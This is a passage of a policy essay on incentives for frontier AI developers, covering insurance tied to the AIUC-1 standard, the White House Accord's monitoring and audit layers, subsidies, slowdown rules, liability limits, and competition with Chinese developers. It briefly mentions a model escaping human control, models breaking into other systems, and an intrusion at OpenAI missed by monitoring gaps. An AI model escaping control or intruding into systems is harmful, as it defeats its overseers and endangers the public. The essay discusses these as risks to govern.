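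A few companies have started selling insurance tied to security standards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, developed a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which covers resistance to attack, data protection, and harmful or false answers. Companies whose agents pass an AIUC-1 audit can get insurance for them. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in February 2026 that it had one of the first such policies.

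This arrangement could partly solve the problem Anderson described, in which sellers look for the most lenient evaluator, because an insurer that relies on a lenient audit has to pay the resulting claims. But the policies mostly cover the everyday mistakes of particular products, for which insurers can collect data. Nobody has comparable data on stolen model weights or a model that escapes human control, and the harm could exceed what any insurer would agree to pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for newer AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower.

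Insurance can also make a company less careful. If the premium stays the same whatever precautions the developer takes, the developer has less reason to take them, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Insurance improves safety only to the extent that insurers can tell good precautions from bad ones, which they currently can't do for the most serious risks.

### Audits and the White House Accord

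On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration now uses for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems.

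These controls address some of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. An auditor who asked which activities nobody was monitoring might have found the gap. The accord could therefore make developers noticeably safer if they carry it out well.

The signatories have considerable freedom to carry out the accord badly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

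Even strict audits might not slow a race. Confirming that a company's controls work gives it no reason to delay training its next model, because arriving early is worth as much as before. The company may feel safe enough to speed up, which in Gan's model offsets part of the benefit. If the results stay private, customers can't reward the companies that did well, and a company that fails its audit loses nothing unless its board decides to act.

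An audit has more force when a bad result stops the work. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the source of Gan's 75% risk of catastrophe, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. The group judged that this would lower that risk to about 40%. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because a developer above the cap has to become safer or wait, whatever its rivals are doing.

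Auditors could also give developers reliable information about each other's conduct, which firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need before they can safely hold back. If a developer ignored an auditor's written warning and later faced a lawsuit, the warning would be damaging evidence against it. But a company free to choose its auditor may prefer one that avoids putting warnings in writing.

### Subsidies and limits on speed

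Subsidies suit precautions that a developer wants to take but finds too expensive, such as defending model weights against foreign spies. Besides money, governments can provide things that companies cannot buy, like the classified threat assessments that Rosen wants the United States to share.

A government subsidy may pay for work the developer would have done anyway, and the developer can then spend the money it saved on training a stronger model. Taxpayers would also be helping some of the world's most valuable companies protect their own property. The government would waste less if it paid for specific measures that the companies have clearly declined to take, such as the more disruptive parts of RAND's level 4. But even a subsidy large enough to cover the cost of security staff would not compensate a racing developer for the delay that security measures cause.

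A common rule addresses that disadvantage, since a developer does not fall behind when everybody has to slow down. None of the laws and agreements described so far limits how fast the leading developers may advance. Companies that arranged a slowdown among themselves could violate competition law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance for weighing the benefits and harms of certain joint ventures and technical standards case by case, but it does not guarantee immunity. A law requiring a slowdown would be safer for the companies because they would be obeying a government rather than making a deal with one another.

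Enforcement would be the hardest part. A developer that secretly breaks a limit gains a lead over every developer that respects it, so there is a strong incentive to cheat even when the rule is working. Inspectors would have to know how many chips each company has and what the chips are used for. They would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which the AI Futures Project expects to be very difficult.

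### Harm too large to pay for

Liability cannot fully deter a company from causing a loss larger than everything it owns. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming high operating and legal costs (Archer, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, 2026). It estimated its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million each (CNA, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, 2026). Several states had sued the company (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026), and they may now have to share what is left with its other creditors.

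The $30 million precaution in the opening example would save a company with $100 million to lose an average of only $2 million a year, however much a court might award its victims. A company with $1 billion to lose would save an average of $20 million and would still refuse. The precaution pays for itself only if the company has at least $1.5 billion to lose.

The leading developers have far more than that at stake. Courts could in principle deter a company worth as much as Anthropic from causing all but the very largest disasters. The objection is much stronger for small companies, and for harms, such as a pandemic, that no company could pay for.

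A lawsuit against a start-up can sometimes extend to a richer company that supports it. Garcia also sued Google, which had ties to Character.AI. Google argued that investing in a company and providing services to it did not make Google responsible for the app, but the judge let the case against Google continue, and Google joined the settlement. Investors and cloud providers that expect to pay for a start-up's accidents have a reason to insist on precautions before supporting it.

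Another reply, proposed by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is for courts to award extra damages when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it could still afford to. But courts would have to estimate how close the disaster had been, and experts would disagree widely.

A government could also make developers buy insurance, but insurers would have to be willing to sell it. The best approach is probably to stop relying on payment after harm occurs and instead require precautions, such as monitoring tests or isolating dangerous models. These requirements work the same way whether the company has $50 million or $1 trillion. Liability is better suited to harms that happen often enough for courts and insurers to learn what they cost.

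### Incumbents and foreign rivals

Strict rules can protect large companies from competition, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. Anthropic earns that in about 40 minutes, but a start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue would spend a quarter of it on the audit. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. Developers can hardly plan for rules they have not seen, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller American developers were unhappy that the government had not published its framework for advanced models.

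Some critics suspect that AI safety rules are meant partly to protect developers from competition. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, calls it "very suspicious timing" that American developers want slower progress just as cheaper Chinese models are taking their customers. She thinks the developers have both genuine safety concerns and commercial worries. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel".

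A rule can be justified even if some of its supporters profit from it, and governments can limit the damage to competition. California's revenue threshold, for example, spares small developers the heaviest duties. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, so a threshold based on what a model can do would protect the public better, if testers could measure it reliably. Von Thun prefers public rules such as the EU's to standards that companies write for themselves, and also supports competition rules that make it easier for customers to switch.

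Having fewer developers might also make the race less dangerous, as in Gan's model, but customers would probably pay higher prices and depend more on the judgement of two or three companies. The possible reduction in danger would be a poor reason to write rules that small companies can't meet.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection to limits on development speed than to liability, because a country can apply its liability law to anyone who sells there, including foreign companies. Under the EU directive, an importer is liable along with a foreign manufacturer, so a victim can sue the importer instead of pursuing a company in China. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A European business that switches to a free Chinese model may therefore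 save on fees but lose a developer that would have shared the liability. This could lead some customers to return to paid models.

But no American law can stop a Chinese developer from training a stronger model in China. How much of their lead American developers would lose by slowing down depends on its size. If it is six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a three-month delay that bound every American developer would use up between a quarter and a half of it. Mozilla estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If that is closer to the truth, the same delay would use up most of the lead.

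Chinese developers may slow down for their own reasons. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Tom's Hardware, but having a safety team doesn't commit a company to any limit. A long slowdown would therefore need an agreement with China that each side could verify. Developers could monitor tests and protect model weights better without waiting for an agreement, because these measures take much less time. Protecting the weights also makes it harder for a foreign rival to catch up by stealing them.
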